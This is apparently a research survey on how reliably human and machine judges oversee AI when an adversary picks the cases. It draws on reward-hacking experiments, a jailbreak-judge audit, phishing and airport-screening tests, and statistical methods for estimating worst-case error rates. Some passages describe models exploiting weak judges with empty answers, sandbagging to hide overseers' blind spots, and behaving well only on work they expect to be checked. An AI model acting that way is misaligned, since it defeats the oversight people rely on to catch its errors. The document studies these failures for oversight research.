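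They could then predict which kind the model would exploit first by multiplying how often the model produced each kind by how often the judge accepted it. The model first exploited the kind with the highest product in all 12 runs, whereas the kind that the judge accepted most often came first in only six. If μ is the distribution of answers before training, the product for each kind is the sum of μ(x) · e(x) over answers of that kind, which is that kind's contribution to the benign error rate.

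The prediction covers only the start of training. In six runs, the model later began to exploit a second kind of empty answer, and in all six the judge accepted it more often than the first. Early in training, a model needs errors that are common enough to find by chance. Once it has found some, it can move towards those with the highest e(x), as the worst-case adversary does from the start.

The model exploited the judge only on problems it had originally solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easier problems, correct answers already earned most of the reward. Testing a judge on easy problems could therefore miss the conditions in which its errors matter most.

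### False acceptances

Training against a judge rewards false acceptances, which tend to outnumber false rejections even before training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on coding and logic problems, with the weaker model judging the stronger. Each judge worked in four formats, some with a critic and some without. False acceptances made up at least 70% of errors in 14 of the 20 combinations of model pair and format, and their share ranged from 43% to 100% across all 20.

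In one set of debates, the judge erred on only 12.1% of answers overall, but it approved a third of the wrong ones. About 26% of the answers were wrong, and the judge rejected fewer than 5% of the right ones.

On the logic problems, false acceptances made up about half of the two judges' errors (55% and 43%) when the judges saw only an answer, and nearly all of them (96% and 92%) when the model also argued for its answer, although the total number of errors fell. Replacing the one-sided argument with a debate reduced false acceptances, as a share of all answers, by 7 to 10 percentage points for three of the five pairs, but did not reduce them for the other two. None of the models had been trained against the judge it faced.

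### An audit of safety judges

Researchers already rely on machine judges to decide whether an attack on an AI model has made it produce harmful output. Developers usually validate these judges on fixed test sets, where they agree very closely with people. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked four such judges against human labels on 2,746 outputs from attacked models, half of them harmful by human judgement, and found that the judges were on average only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. For one judge and one target model, the AUC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack. In Wang's runs, even the worst judge started above that range.

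The contrast exaggerates the effect of the attacks. People labelled only outputs that a fifth automated judge had flagged as harmful, which removed the plain refusals that any judge would classify correctly. Even when researchers sent harmful requests to one model without an attack, one judge was right only 45% of the time. Much of the fall in accuracy probably came from how the audit selected its sample.

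But an attacker who generates many outputs and keeps whichever one a judge flags is selecting in the same way. One of the attacks did this with up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, going by the judges' verdicts, it looked like the most successful attack, but it came last once the researchers corrected for false alarms. Agreement among the judges was not a reliable sign that they were right, since on some kinds of request they were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong.

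### Machine judges as stand-ins for people

The best argument for using machine judges in place of people is that they often agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), three people rated 150 responses for harmfulness. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, a machine judge's agreement with the average of two people was 0.786, and the third person's was 0.807. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared three leading models with medical and scientific graders and found agreement within the range that other studies report between human graders.

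Researchers also use strong judges in place of ground truth to detect when a model is exploiting a weaker judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) explains why this can work. A fixed bias shifts all of a judge's scores by the same amount, so it cannot make the strong judge's scores fall while the weaker judge's scores rise. However, if the strong judge shares the weaker judge's blind spots, its scores will rise too, as those of Zhou's 14B judge did, so the method can miss some of the exploitation.

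People and machines can agree on scores yet struggle with different cases. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted the many-facet Rasch model separately to ratings of 1,600 news summaries by eight people and 17 language models. The two sets of quality estimates correlated at 0.37. Cong and colleagues then measured how far the ratings of each summary on each criterion departed from the Rasch model's predictions. Those departures correlated at only 0.145 between people and machines. Between the human experts and the larger language models, the rank correlation was 0.69 for quality but 0.09 for the departures. The language models' ratings were most erratic on faithfulness to the source, and people's on coherence.

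An erratic rating may still be correct, and chance variation among a few raters would lower the correlation even if both groups found the same summaries hard. Shi and colleagues had correct answers to check against, and found a correlation of 0.41 between human and model errors. Neither study involved an adversary, but together they suggest that the questions that fool machine judges would be a poor guide to the questions that fool people.

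The shape of the curve is more likely to carry over to human judges. Approval rises with optimisation, and accuracy stalls or falls once exploiting the judge's errors becomes easier than improving. Whether accuracy improves first seems to depend on the task and the model. Kenton and colleagues found that it did, while none of Wang's combinations gained more than 4 percentage points. The process doesn't require a machine judge, and the theorem on best-of-n sampling also allows performance to improve and then decline. Wen and colleagues' two measurements with people fit the rising part of the curve.

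The size and speed of the effect are much less certain. Training raised the log-odds of a false acceptance by 0.8 to 1.0 in Wen and colleagues' experiments, by about 1.6 in Zhou's main experiment, and by 1.4 to more than 4 in Wang's. The effect may be smaller in Wen and colleagues' experiments because people are harder to fool. But their models trained on imitations of human approval and never on the evaluators themselves, which would also explain a smaller effect.

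At 64 answers per step, Wang's machine judges reached the halfway point after roughly 1,200 to 12,000 verdicts, a tenfold range even though they faced the same model. A person giving 200 verdicts a day would need between six days and two months to give that many. In that time a person might tire or notice a recurring trick, whereas a frozen judge does neither. Safeguards may not carry over between people and machine judges, since Carro and colleagues found that debate helped people but had no consistent effect on machine judges.

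Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their judge and model had similar designs and training data, unlike a person and the far more capable AI they oversee. But Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect developers to use each generation of models to judge the next, with people designing the rules and auditing the results. For that kind of oversight, these experiments directly test the kind of judge developers would use.

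## Human inspectors whose opponents choose the cases

Office workers decide whether to trust emails, and airport screeners decide whether to let bags through. Human opponents choose what reaches them, much as a strategic AI could choose what reaches its overseers. Employers and auditors in both fields test staff with fake attacks, so they know the right answer and can count the mistakes.

### Ten phishing messages and one average

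Phishing emails are meant to trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed tests that UC San Diego Health, a large healthcare organisation, ran on 19,789 employees in 2023. Each employee received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months. The emails came from a set of ten, and each employee was randomly assigned which ones they received and in what order. Employees failed if they clicked the link, which amounts to a false acceptance.

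| Subject of the message | Share of recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.8% |
| Account login | 1.9% |
| Enrolment for staff benefits | 7.6% |
| Shared Microsoft document | 9.0% |
| Medical file on OneDrive | 9.2% |
| Document to sign | 9.6% |
| Building evacuation | 10.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 18.6% |
| Dress code | 27.7% |
| Vacation policy | 30.8% |

The average click rate across all the emails sent was 12.7%. An attacker who used only the vacation message would have got 30.8%, 2.4 times the average. If the organisation had tested its staff with only the password and login messages, it would have reported a click rate below 2%, about a seventeenth of the vacation message's rate. Nearly 18,000 people received the vacation message, so the sampling error is under one percentage point, too small to explain its high click rate.

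The ten click rates have a standard deviation of about 1.1 in log-odds, between those of the narrow and wide pools in the earlier example. The bound Kε is uninformative here because the vacation message made up 12% of the emails, which makes K about 8 and puts the bound above 100%.

A real attacker might do better than 30.8%, since they could send more than ten messages and vary the text between recipients. But the organisation had set its email filter to let the simulated messages through, and the filter might have blocked real ones.

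Training made much less difference than the choice of message. Four of the five groups of employees saw training material whenever they clicked, and the fifth saw only an error page. On average, the trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained group's. For the vacation message, the click rate was 31.0% without training and between 29.9% and 32.0% in the four trained groups. The training was easy to ignore, and more than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), a 15-month study of more than 14,000 employees at another organisation, found no benefit from training and some signs that it made people more susceptible.

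The hospital data also give some evidence on whether people who do well on ordinary cases keep doing well. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once and 9.8% clicked at least three times. If everyone had been equally likely to click on a given message, those figures would have been about 65% and 5%, so some people were more susceptible than others. But hundreds of employees avoided seven messages and then clicked on the eighth, so a person's clean record was only weak evidence that they would avoid the next one.

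An attacker may need only one click. If employees decide independently, even the password message would get at least one click from 100 recipients about 84% of the time. But any of those recipients could also notice the attack and report it. Lain and colleagues found that employees' reports of suspicious emails let the company detect new campaigns quickly, with a manageable amount of extra work. An AI that submits each output to a single reviewer would not face the risk that another recipient reports it.

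### Rating difficulty before anyone clicks

A falling click rate in phishing exercises may mean that employees have become more careful or that the latest message was easier to spot. *Categorizing human phishing difficulty* (Steves, Greene and Theofanos, 2020) argues that organisations should expect click rates to vary with how hard a message is for its audience to detect. It proposed the Phish Scale to rate this difficulty, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) now publishes the scale with a user guide.

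The scale rates an email's difficulty as low, medium or high by combining two measures. The first covers the cues that could reveal the email as phishing, which NIST sorts into errors, technical indicators, visual presentation, language and content, and common tactics. The second covers how well the email's premise fits the recipients' work and expectations, which the person running the test scores on five elements. An email with few cues and a plausible premise is hard to detect. The difficulty rating helps testers interpret the click rate. NIST warns that a low click rate can create a false sense of security when the emails were too easy or resembled an earlier exercise.

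The Phish Scale rates a message from its features and, unlike an item response model, needs no verdicts, so an organisation or an attacker can use it on a message nobody has received yet. It can also rate the same message differently for different audiences, since a premise about patient records may convince nurses but not accountants.

Three categories are still too coarse to show what an attacker could achieve. At UC San Diego Health, the three most effective messages had an average click rate of 25%, but the best of them reached 31%. Theme can be an even poorer guide. The messages about benefits enrolment and vacation policy both concerned staff benefits, yet one got four times as many clicks as the other.

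### Why people miss rare targets

In phishing tests, the difficulty comes from the message. People's error rates on the same material can also change with how often problems appear. Breast screening in North America finds cancer in three or four of every 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, while the target in a standard laboratory search task is present half the time.

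People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites work by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, among other studies, for the finding that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% or fewer of images. In one simulated baggage search, described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Studies have found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

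People who rarely see a target become less willing to report one. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, they find fewer of the real targets, raise fewer false alarms, look at fewer objects in each image and decide more quickly that nothing is there. In the many-facet model, their severity falls, and their ability may also fall because they search less thoroughly.

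This is why a test set half full of faults can understate how many faults an overseer will miss at work. Suppose a reviewer takes a test in which half the answers are wrong, then starts a job in which 1% are wrong. The miss rate quadruples, as in the baggage experiment, and the whole change is a fall in severity:

| | Test (50% wrong) | Work (1% wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers approved | 10% | 40% |
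| Right answers rejected | 10% | 1.8% |
| Overall error rate | 10% | 2.2% |

The overall error rate is much lower at work, even though each wrong answer is four times as likely to get past the reviewer. The bound Kε would not have predicted this, because the chance of error e(x) itself rose for every wrong answer.

An adversary could exploit this by submitting wrong answers less often. If half of its submissions were wrong, this reviewer would catch nine wrong answers for every one approved. If only 1% were wrong, the reviewer would catch three for every two approved. Fewer wrong answers would get through in total, but an adversary that needed only a few successes would be much less likely to be caught.

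The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slowing people down and having two people search together. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection of rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets more quickly and accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal, but that rarity had a stronger influence than reward.

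Airports have tried to keep targets common by showing screeners false ones. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2000), a report by the auditing agency of the US Congress, describes a system that occasionally projects images of guns and explosives onto screeners' X-ray monitors and records whether they respond. If the system runs all the time, screeners see real threats among the projected ones, so the recorded miss rate could be a fair estimate for threats that look similar. It is little help in estimating how often screeners miss kinds of threats that nobody thought to project. A similar idea has had limited success in medicine, where *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra test cases did not improve sensitivity over having each case screened twice.

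### Covert tests at airports

US authorities also send undercover testers through airport checkpoints with fake bombs and other forbidden objects. In government tests, screeners missed 13% of the objects in 1978 and 20% in 1987. These were standard test objects, which are easier to spot than realistic bombs. According to GAO's 2001 testimony *Aviation Security*, screeners' performance "declines significantly" as tests come closer to what a terrorist might do.

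The government has kept most later results secret, but GAO reported in 2000 on a joint test with another country that used the same procedures and test objects. The other country's screeners detected objects at more than twice the rate of US screeners. Since their rate could not exceed 100%, the US screeners must have missed over half the objects.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) took over airport screening after the attacks of September 2001. In *Frustrated Travelers* (Roth, 2016), the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees TSA, could describe the latest covert test results only as "troubling and disappointing". A report from the same office (DHS OIG, 2019) said that an earlier round of tests had found no improvement in checked-baggage screening since 2009, despite $540 million spent on equipment and $11 million on training. CBS News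 reported in *A security warning, buried* that the results of an audit completed in November 2025 were still classified in March 2026, and that the department had restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them TSA's leaders.

Even if these failure rates were public, they would be hard to compare with a routine miss rate, because none exists. Screeners found nearly 23,000 firearms between 1990 and 1999, but nobody knows how many they missed. Occasionally a passenger passes one checkpoint with a loaded gun and is caught at the next airport, which shows that misses happen but not how often.

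The covert tests also differ in that they measure the whole checkpoint, not only the person running it. Roth attributed the failures to a mixture of faulty technology and human error. When a tester gets through because a scanner failed, the inspector has not necessarily made a mistake.

A change in the mix of test objects can produce a false trend. GAO found that the combined detection rate for carry-on bags rose between 1998 and 1999, although screeners got worse at spotting both standard objects and realistic bombs. Testers had used more of the standard objects, which are easier to spot. For example, suppose screeners detect 90% of standard objects and 50% of bombs in one year, and 88% and 48% in the next. If standard objects make up half the tests in the first year and 80% in the second, the combined rate rises from 70% to 80%.

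Screeners may also know that a test is under way. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) compared tests run by local airport staff with tests of the same scenarios run by visiting teams from TSA headquarters. Screeners detected fewer threats at checkpoints when the visitors ran the tests. GAO saw a local test coordinator standing at the checkpoint during tests, and a screener at another airport said staff recognised the test bag because testers always used the same one. The contents of the bags also varied between local teams, so some of the gap may reflect how well each team hid the object.

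One set of tests also neglected a route that attackers might choose. TSA's risk assessment listed 20 ways to attack through the lanes that give trusted passengers a lighter check, but only one of the 30 scenarios that TSA's screener-testing office used in 2017 involved those lanes. The office had relied mainly on its own judgement about which procedures screeners tended to get wrong. This is a reasonable way to look for weak spots, but it does not show how often attackers could succeed through a route that the testers overlook.

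### Which findings apply to overseers of AI

Overseers of AI, such as reviewers of AI-written code or research, are probably also more reliable on some cases than on others. At UC San Diego Health, the same workforce was about 17 times as likely to click on one message as on another, and the studies of X-rays and of GPT-4's answers found large differences in difficulty between cases.

The effect of rarity is a little less certain, because most of the evidence concerns people searching images. But *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that older research on vigilance, in which people watched for brief signals, also suggested that people miss rare items more often. Overseers of an AI agent that nearly always behaves well would also be watching for rare events.

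These error rates are unlikely to carry over to people reviewing AI research. An employee may click on an email in a second or two without thinking of the click as a judgment, and a screener looks for a limited range of objects. A person reviewing AI research has more time but must decide whether a long argument is sound. The opponents also differ, because phishers and smugglers risk arrest and may learn little from a failed attempt, while an AI in training can receive thousands of verdicts and adjust to each one.

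Testers in these fields also know the right answer, because they wrote the fake email or hid the fake bomb themselves. Developers can likewise plant known faults in an AI's work and measure how often reviewers miss faults of those kinds. But when a reviewer misses a fault that the AI introduced itself, there may be no later event, such as a stolen password or a gun found at the next airport, that reveals the mistake.

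## Estimating the error rate on questions an adversary would choose

The share of planted faults that reviewers miss depends on which faults the developers plant. To learn how often reviewers would err if the AI chose the faults, developers could try to predict the rate from verdicts on ordinary questions. Or they could have a model search for questions that reviewers get wrong and measure the error rate on what it finds. Prediction takes much less effort, and research on exams shows when to trust it.

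### Choices that depend on hidden knowledge

In computerised adaptive testing, a program picks each question in the light of the candidate's earlier answers, so strong candidates see harder questions than weak ones. Item response models still estimate ability and difficulty correctly from the results. The probability of everything that happened in the exam is a product over the questions:

P(record) = Π P(question chosen | earlier answers) · P(answer | θ, b)

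The program chooses questions using only the recorded answers, so the term for its choice contains neither θ nor b. The abilities and difficulties that make the record most probable are therefore the same whether or not researchers model the choices. Jewsbury, Lu and van Rijn call this internal selection in *A General Framework for Modeling Missing Data Due to Item Selection*. External selection uses information from outside the test, such as a candidate's education level, and researchers can allow for it if they have that information too.

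An adversary that chose questions using only the researchers' log of verdicts would cause no more problems than an adaptive test. An adversary that knows something about the judges that nobody recorded is more dangerous. Suppose each of 20 questions reliably fools 10% of judges, drawn at random separately for each question. An adversary who knows only the error rates can pick any of the 20 and will succeed 10% of the time. An adversary who also knows which questions a particular judge would get wrong will succeed whenever there is at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. The difficulty estimates are correct in both cases, but the model's prediction of 10% is right only for the first adversary.

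The closest case researchers have studied is an exam that lets candidates choose which questions to answer. Pena, Costa and Oliveira (2018), in *A new item response theory model to adjust data allowing examinee choice*, give two conditions under which the standard analysis remains valid. Candidates must be unable to tell which questions they would get right, and stronger candidates must not generally prefer easier or harder questions than weaker candidates do.

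Thissen, Wainer and Wang (1993), in *On the Viability of Some Untestable Assumptions in Equating Exams*, tested whether this holds by asking students to choose between questions and then making them answer all of them, and found that it did not. Pena and colleagues recount that in one pair, only 20% of students preferred the much harder question, and those students would have done far better on the other one. The students who preferred the easier question did better than that 20% on both. An examiner who saw only the chosen answers could not have known any of this. Thissen and colleagues concluded that an exam with choice can be fair only when the choice is unnecessary.

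Candidates know only some of their own weaknesses. Patterson (2013), in *Examining the Impact of Examinee-Selected Constructed Response Items*, describes an essay experiment in which 61% to 92% of candidates, depending on the topic they preferred, chose the topic that earned them the higher mark. A model trained on thousands of a judge's verdicts might predict where that judge will err better than the judge can.

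Letting someone choose the questions also distorts later estimates of how hard those questions are. Pena and colleagues describe simulations in which candidates picked questions they expected to get right, which made those questions look too easy. An adversary that picks questions a judge will get wrong would make them look harder than they are for judges in general.

The usual remedy is to collect answers that the chooser had no influence over. Wainer and Thissen (1994), in *On Examinee Choice in Educational Testing*, say that an exam can let candidates choose their questions only if the examiners also gather data from an unselected sample of fully motivated candidates. Researchers could do something similar with overseers by having each judge rule both on the questions an AI picked for that judge and on others it passed over from the same list. If judges err more than the model predicts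 on the picked questions but not on the others, the AI is probably using information that the model leaves out.

### Predicting difficulty from the text

An adversary may also submit questions that nobody has judged before. To predict the error rate on those, researchers have to estimate difficulty from the question itself.

In 2024 BEA, a workshop on educational technology, ran a contest to predict the difficulty of 667 retired questions from the US medical licensing exam. Seventeen teams took part. The winner's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.25 with the true difficulties and a typical error of 0.299, hardly better than the 0.311 from predicting the average difficulty every time.

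Results have since improved. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, asked language models which of two questions was harder and combined many of these comparisons into one scale. Combining this scale with other signals, such as how confidently models answered each question, gave a correlation of 0.447 on the contest's test questions and 0.494 on an exam for physician assistants. Claude Opus 5 did about as well (0.443 and 0.488) when it rated each question's difficulty directly.

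A correlation of 0.45 leaves about 80% of the variation in difficulty unexplained. In the wide pool from the earlier example, judges err on 10% of random questions, and an adversary who can identify the hardest of 100 raises that to 69%. With predictions as good as the 2024 winner's, the adversary would raise it to about 19%, and with a correlation of 0.45, to about 28%. Predicting difficulty from text alone therefore gives an adversary a useful advantage, but researchers who relied on the same predictions would badly underestimate the error rate that an adversary with better information could cause.

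Asking several models and looking for agreement would not help much. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared more than 20 models on four exams in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* and found that the models' difficulty estimates had an average correlation of 0.28 with actual difficulty for students. The estimates agreed more with one another than with the students' results. Larger models were not reliably better, and the more advanced ones tended to underestimate how much students would struggle.

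All these questions come from exams, whose writers follow rules against wordiness, red herrings and accidental clues. Xiong and colleagues think these rules make difficulty harder to predict. AI-written work isn't written to such rules, so its difficulty might be easier to predict from the text, unless the AI has learned to hide the signs.

### Searching for questions that judges get wrong

A direct measurement replaces the prediction with an adversary that researchers control:

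1. Researchers fix the adversary's powers. They decide whether it may change the answer, the sub-question or the presentation, how many candidate questions it may try, and what it knows about the judges.
2. They divide the judges at random into a search group and a test group.
3. A model proposes questions, sees the search group's verdicts and refines its proposals. When it has used up its tries, it submits one question.
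4. Researchers establish the correct verdict on that question, either because they planted the error or by asking a panel with more time and expertise.
5. Judges in the test group rule on the submitted question without knowing where it came from.
6. Researchers repeat the whole search many times at several levels of effort and plot the error rate against effort.

The adversary's powers need to be specified first because the number of tries can matter more than the method. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on testing AI models with attacks, cites an experiment in which researchers sent one model harmful requests 50 times each, using no special technique. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests, a success rate that rivalled those of sophisticated attacks. An error rate for human judges would be just as hard to interpret without knowing how many tries the adversary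 had.

Testing the questions on new judges guards against questions that looked hard only by luck. It also shows whether a weakness is common or limited to a few people in the search group. If the AI will face the same few reviewers every day, researchers should instead test new questions on the people from the search group, since the AI could also exploit their individual weaknesses once it is in use.

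Suppose there are 20 search judges and 40 test judges, and that the adversary submits only wrong answers, so that every error is a false acceptance. The researchers run 100 separate searches at each level of effort, which gives 100 submitted answers per level, and four test judges rule on each. The results might look like this:

| Candidates tried per search | Verdicts used in searching | Wrong answers approved by test judges | Error rate (95% interval) |
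|---|---|---|---|
| None (random wrong answer) | 0 | 40 of 400 | 10% (7–15%) |
| 10 | 1,000 | 88 of 400 | 22% (17–28%) |
| 100 | 10,000 | 152 of 400 | 38% (32–45%) |

The intervals allow for the tendency of the four verdicts on each answer to agree. If their correlation is 0.3, then 400 verdicts give about as much information as 400 / (1 + 3 × 0.3), or about 211, independent ones. Differences between judges would widen the intervals a little more. Asking more judges about each answer would help less than running more searches, because even 400 verdicts on one answer would reveal very little about what the next search would find.

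This is a lot of work for the judges. Each search judge gives 550 verdicts. Each test judge rules on 30 wrong answers, but people miss more faults when faults are rare, so the researchers have to mix these with right answers in a realistic proportion. If 10% of the answers that overseers see at work are wrong, each test judge must also rule on 270 right answers, and if 1% are wrong, on 2,970. Searches with 1,000 tries would take 100,000 more verdicts, so researchers would have to search against a model of the judges, as Dezfouli and colleagues did, and use people only for the final test. That would lower the measured error rate wherever the model and the people have different weaknesses.

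The same design can show whether the judges who do best on ordinary questions also do best on questions an adversary chooses, but it needs more judges and more answers from each. Ten answers per judge at each level are too few to score individuals. Even with perfectly accurate scores, an observed correlation of 0.5 among 40 judges would have a 95% interval of 0.22 to 0.70, and 150 judges would narrow it only to 0.37 to 0.61.

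### Where the correct verdicts come from

Planted errors are the easiest source of ground truth, and some collections already exist. *FindTheFlaws* covers medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and the invented language Lojban. Its flawed solutions come with notes on what is wrong, which experts wrote or checked. Some flaws are mistakes a language model made unprompted, while others were written by an expert or introduced by a model on request.

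These notes let researchers check whether a judge rejected an answer for the right reason. If a judge rejects a flawed proof only because of its formatting, an adversary could fix the formatting and the judge might accept the proof. Given 160 flawed solutions to medical questions, one clinician identified the actual flaw in 34% of them, compared with 80% for the best AI model. The clinician worked alone, whereas the reference answers drew on several clinicians. A search could start from such a collection and look for the topics, wordings and kinds of flaw that judges miss most often. But *FindTheFlaws* warns that the errors in its dataset may differ from those a deceptive model would make, so a search confined to them would cover only part of what an adversary could submit.

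A panel can rule on errors that nobody planted, but it makes mistakes of its own. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the standard formula for the effect of such mistakes, which here becomes

measured error rate = h · r + f · (1 − r)

where r is the judges' true error rate, h is the share of their errors that the panel catches, and f is the share of their correct verdicts that the panel wrongly marks as errors. If r is 10%, h is 90% and f is 5%, the measured rate is 13.5%. Researchers who know h and f can work backwards to the true rate. They would go wrong if they assumed that h was the same for adversarial questions, because arguments that fool the judges may fool the panel too. If h fell to 60%, a true error rate of 40% would show up as 27%.

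### Extrapolating beyond the effort tested

A real adversary may be able to try far more questions than researchers can. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a method for a similar problem, in which a model behaves well on 1,000 test requests but might fail on one of the next 100,000. They estimated each request's chance of producing the bad behaviour and extrapolated from the ten requests with the highest estimates.

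The method applies to judges, with p as the share of judges who get a question wrong. It converts each p into a score, −ln(−ln p). For many kinds of distribution, extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, implies that the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of questions. Suppose that in a random sample, one question in 100 fools at least 40% of judges and one in 1,000 fools at least 60%. The scores are 0.09 and 0.67, a rise of 0.58 for each tenfold increase. One question in 10,000 should then score at least 1.26, which means it fools at least 75% of judges, and one in 100,000 should fool at least 85%.

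When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the results for 90,000, the largest number they tested, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous information were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the requests instead of only the most dangerous ones, was too low 72% of the time.

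A forecast that is off by a factor of ten is tolerable if it puts a risk at one in a million instead of one in 100,000, but not if it puts an error rate at 5% instead of 50%. In the experiment most like a panel of judges, the researchers estimated each request's chance of success by sampling 100 or more outputs. The forecasts were off by 17 percentage points on average, and in 75% of cases they correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. Judges' verdicts are also much more expensive than a model's outputs. Thirty verdicts on each of 1,000 questions would add up to 30,000 verdicts and still give only a rough estimate of p for each question.

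The method assumes that the test questions and the later ones come from the same distribution. It therefore forecasts the success of an adversary who draws many questions from μ and submits the hardest, but not of one who invents new kinds of question. For example, the empty answers that fooled Lyu and colleagues' machine judges were so rare that a sample of 1,000 would probably have missed them. The ten highest scores would then all have come from ordinary wrong answers, and a line fitted to those ten points could not have predicted how well the empty answers would work.

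Researchers can also extend the curve from the search experiment. In the example, the log-odds of an error rose by 0.93 with the first ten tries and by another 0.78 when the tries went from 10 to 100. If they rose by 0.78 again from 100 to 1,000 tries, the error rate would reach 57%. This method does cover invented questions, but it extrapolates from three points, and the error rate could jump if a longer search found a new trick.

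### Reweighting ordinary verdicts

If researchers know which kinds of question an AI favours, they can give those kinds more weight in the benign sample:

error rate under ν = Σ μ(x) · [ν(x) / μ(x)] · e(x)

The ratio in brackets is the weight. If an AI makes a certain kind of question five times as common as before, each verdict on a question of that kind counts five times. This works well when the weights are small and each kind is narrow enough that judges err about equally often on all the questions in it.

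Reweighting a benign sample works badly when the adversary concentrates on a rare kind of question. Suppose that kind makes up 1% of μ and 95% of ν. A benign sample of 1,000 contains about ten such questions, each with a weight of 95, and the other 990 hardly count. The sample is then about as informative as 11 verdicts on questions drawn from ν. If judges erred on five of the ten, the 95% interval for their error rate on that kind would run from 24% to 76%.

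If a kind of question makes up 0.01% of μ, there is a 90% chance that the sample contains none of that kind. Reweighting can't help then, because there are no verdicts on those questions to weight. The calculation still produces an estimate, but it is based entirely on questions the adversary is avoiding. Researchers should therefore report what share of ν falls on kinds of question for which they have, say, at least 30 benign verdicts, and measure the error rate on the other kinds directly.

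### Sampling during deployment

Once an AI is in use, developers can estimate the error rate without guessing ν or using K or μ. They can draw a random sample of the questions that reached the judges each month and pay a better panel to rule on them again. If the panel finds nine errors in 300 verdicts, the estimated error rate under that month's ν is 3%, with a 95% interval of 1.6% to 5.6%.

Developers have to keep sampling because ν can change with every update to the AI and as the AI learns what its judges approve. Samples of 300 a month would reveal a jump from 3% to 10% at once, but a rise from 3% to 6% could easily be mistaken for chance for a month or two. Developers also have to draw each sample after the AI has submitted its work, because otherwise the AI could behave well on the questions it expected them to check.

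Jones and colleagues likewise suggest updating their forecast from live data. They expect this to make it less vulnerable to differences between testing and deployment, because the data come from deployment. Developers might then be able to see that results on the worst questions are getting worse before the average changes.

Neither approach protects against a rare disaster. If one approval in 10,000 is catastrophic, a sample of 300 will contain no catastrophic approvals 97% of the time. No amount of past sampling can reveal what an AI would submit if it were waiting for a better opportunity.

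### A search that stops too early

A search shows only the error rate that one adversary reached with a given effort, so a stronger adversary might reach a higher one. The result can still be enough to reject a safety argument. If the argument needs an error rate of at most 5% and a search reaches 38%, the argument fails, no matter how much higher the true worst case is. Accepting a safety argument is harder, because a low rate could mean either that the judges are robust or that the search was poor.

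Researchers can distinguish these by planting weaknesses in the judges. Suppose they secretly give both groups of judges a reference sheet containing 20 false statements. If the search finds and exploits 18 of them, it misses about 10% of weaknesses of this kind, with a 95% interval of 3% to 30%. Without such a check, a flat curve is weak evidence of safety. However, natural blind spots may be harder to find than false statements on a sheet.

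A search can also overstate the danger because, as Jones and colleagues point out, optimisation may turn up cases too rare ever to arise in practice. Questions that only a deliberate search would find are irrelevant if the AI errs by accident, but highly relevant if it runs such a search itself.

### A searching model that holds back

The model best able to find an overseer's weaknesses may be the one the overseer is supposed to check, and that model might benefit from hiding them. Another model or human experts would not have that motive, but they may be less skilled at finding the weaknesses. If the model is trained with rewards for causing fresh judges to err, holding back lowers its reward. However, if it never tries a certain trick, it gets no reward for that trick, so the training doesn't push it to reveal the trick.

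The random sample is a useful check on the searching model because it doesn't depend on that model. If one random question in 100 fools at least 40% of judges, a competent search through 100 candidates should get fairly close to 40%, though it will fall short because it has to recognise the hardest question from very few verdicts. A result of 15% would suggest that the model was either incompetent or deliberately underperforming. The planted weaknesses serve the same purpose, provided the model cannot recognise them as a test. Both checks can catch a model that underperforms on ordinary weaknesses, but they would miss one that searched honestly for those and withheld one exceptional trick.

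### Questions without an agreed answer

Wei Dai's objection to Irving's proposal applies to every method that counts errors, since many of the most important questions have no known answers. Even in *FindTheFlaws*, where the questions were meant to have definite answers, experts marked 98% of the programming items as unambiguous and ready to use, but only 70% of the medical items and 63% of the Lojban items. Researchers reasonably leave ambiguous items out of a test, but an adversary could well prefer to ask them.

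Researchers can sometimes detect judges' errors without knowing the correct answer. Suppose they randomly assign judges to two groups. One group sees a claim with an AI's best argument for it, and 70% approve the claim. The other group sees the opposite claim with the AI's best argument for that, and 60% approve. If exactly one of the two claims is true, the false-acceptance rate on that question is at least 60%, because at least 60% of the judges who saw each claim approved it.

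This gives a lower limit on the error rate for factual questions that no panel can settle, including many about AI research. It misses cases where judges firmly believe a falsehood and reject the truth however well the AI argues for it, because they then approve only one of the two claims. It also doesn't apply to questions of value where neither side is simply true. Researchers can still measure how much an argument changes judges' views on those questions, but to call the change an error they need a standard such as Irving and Askell's ideal of unlimited time and knowledge, which no panel can supply.
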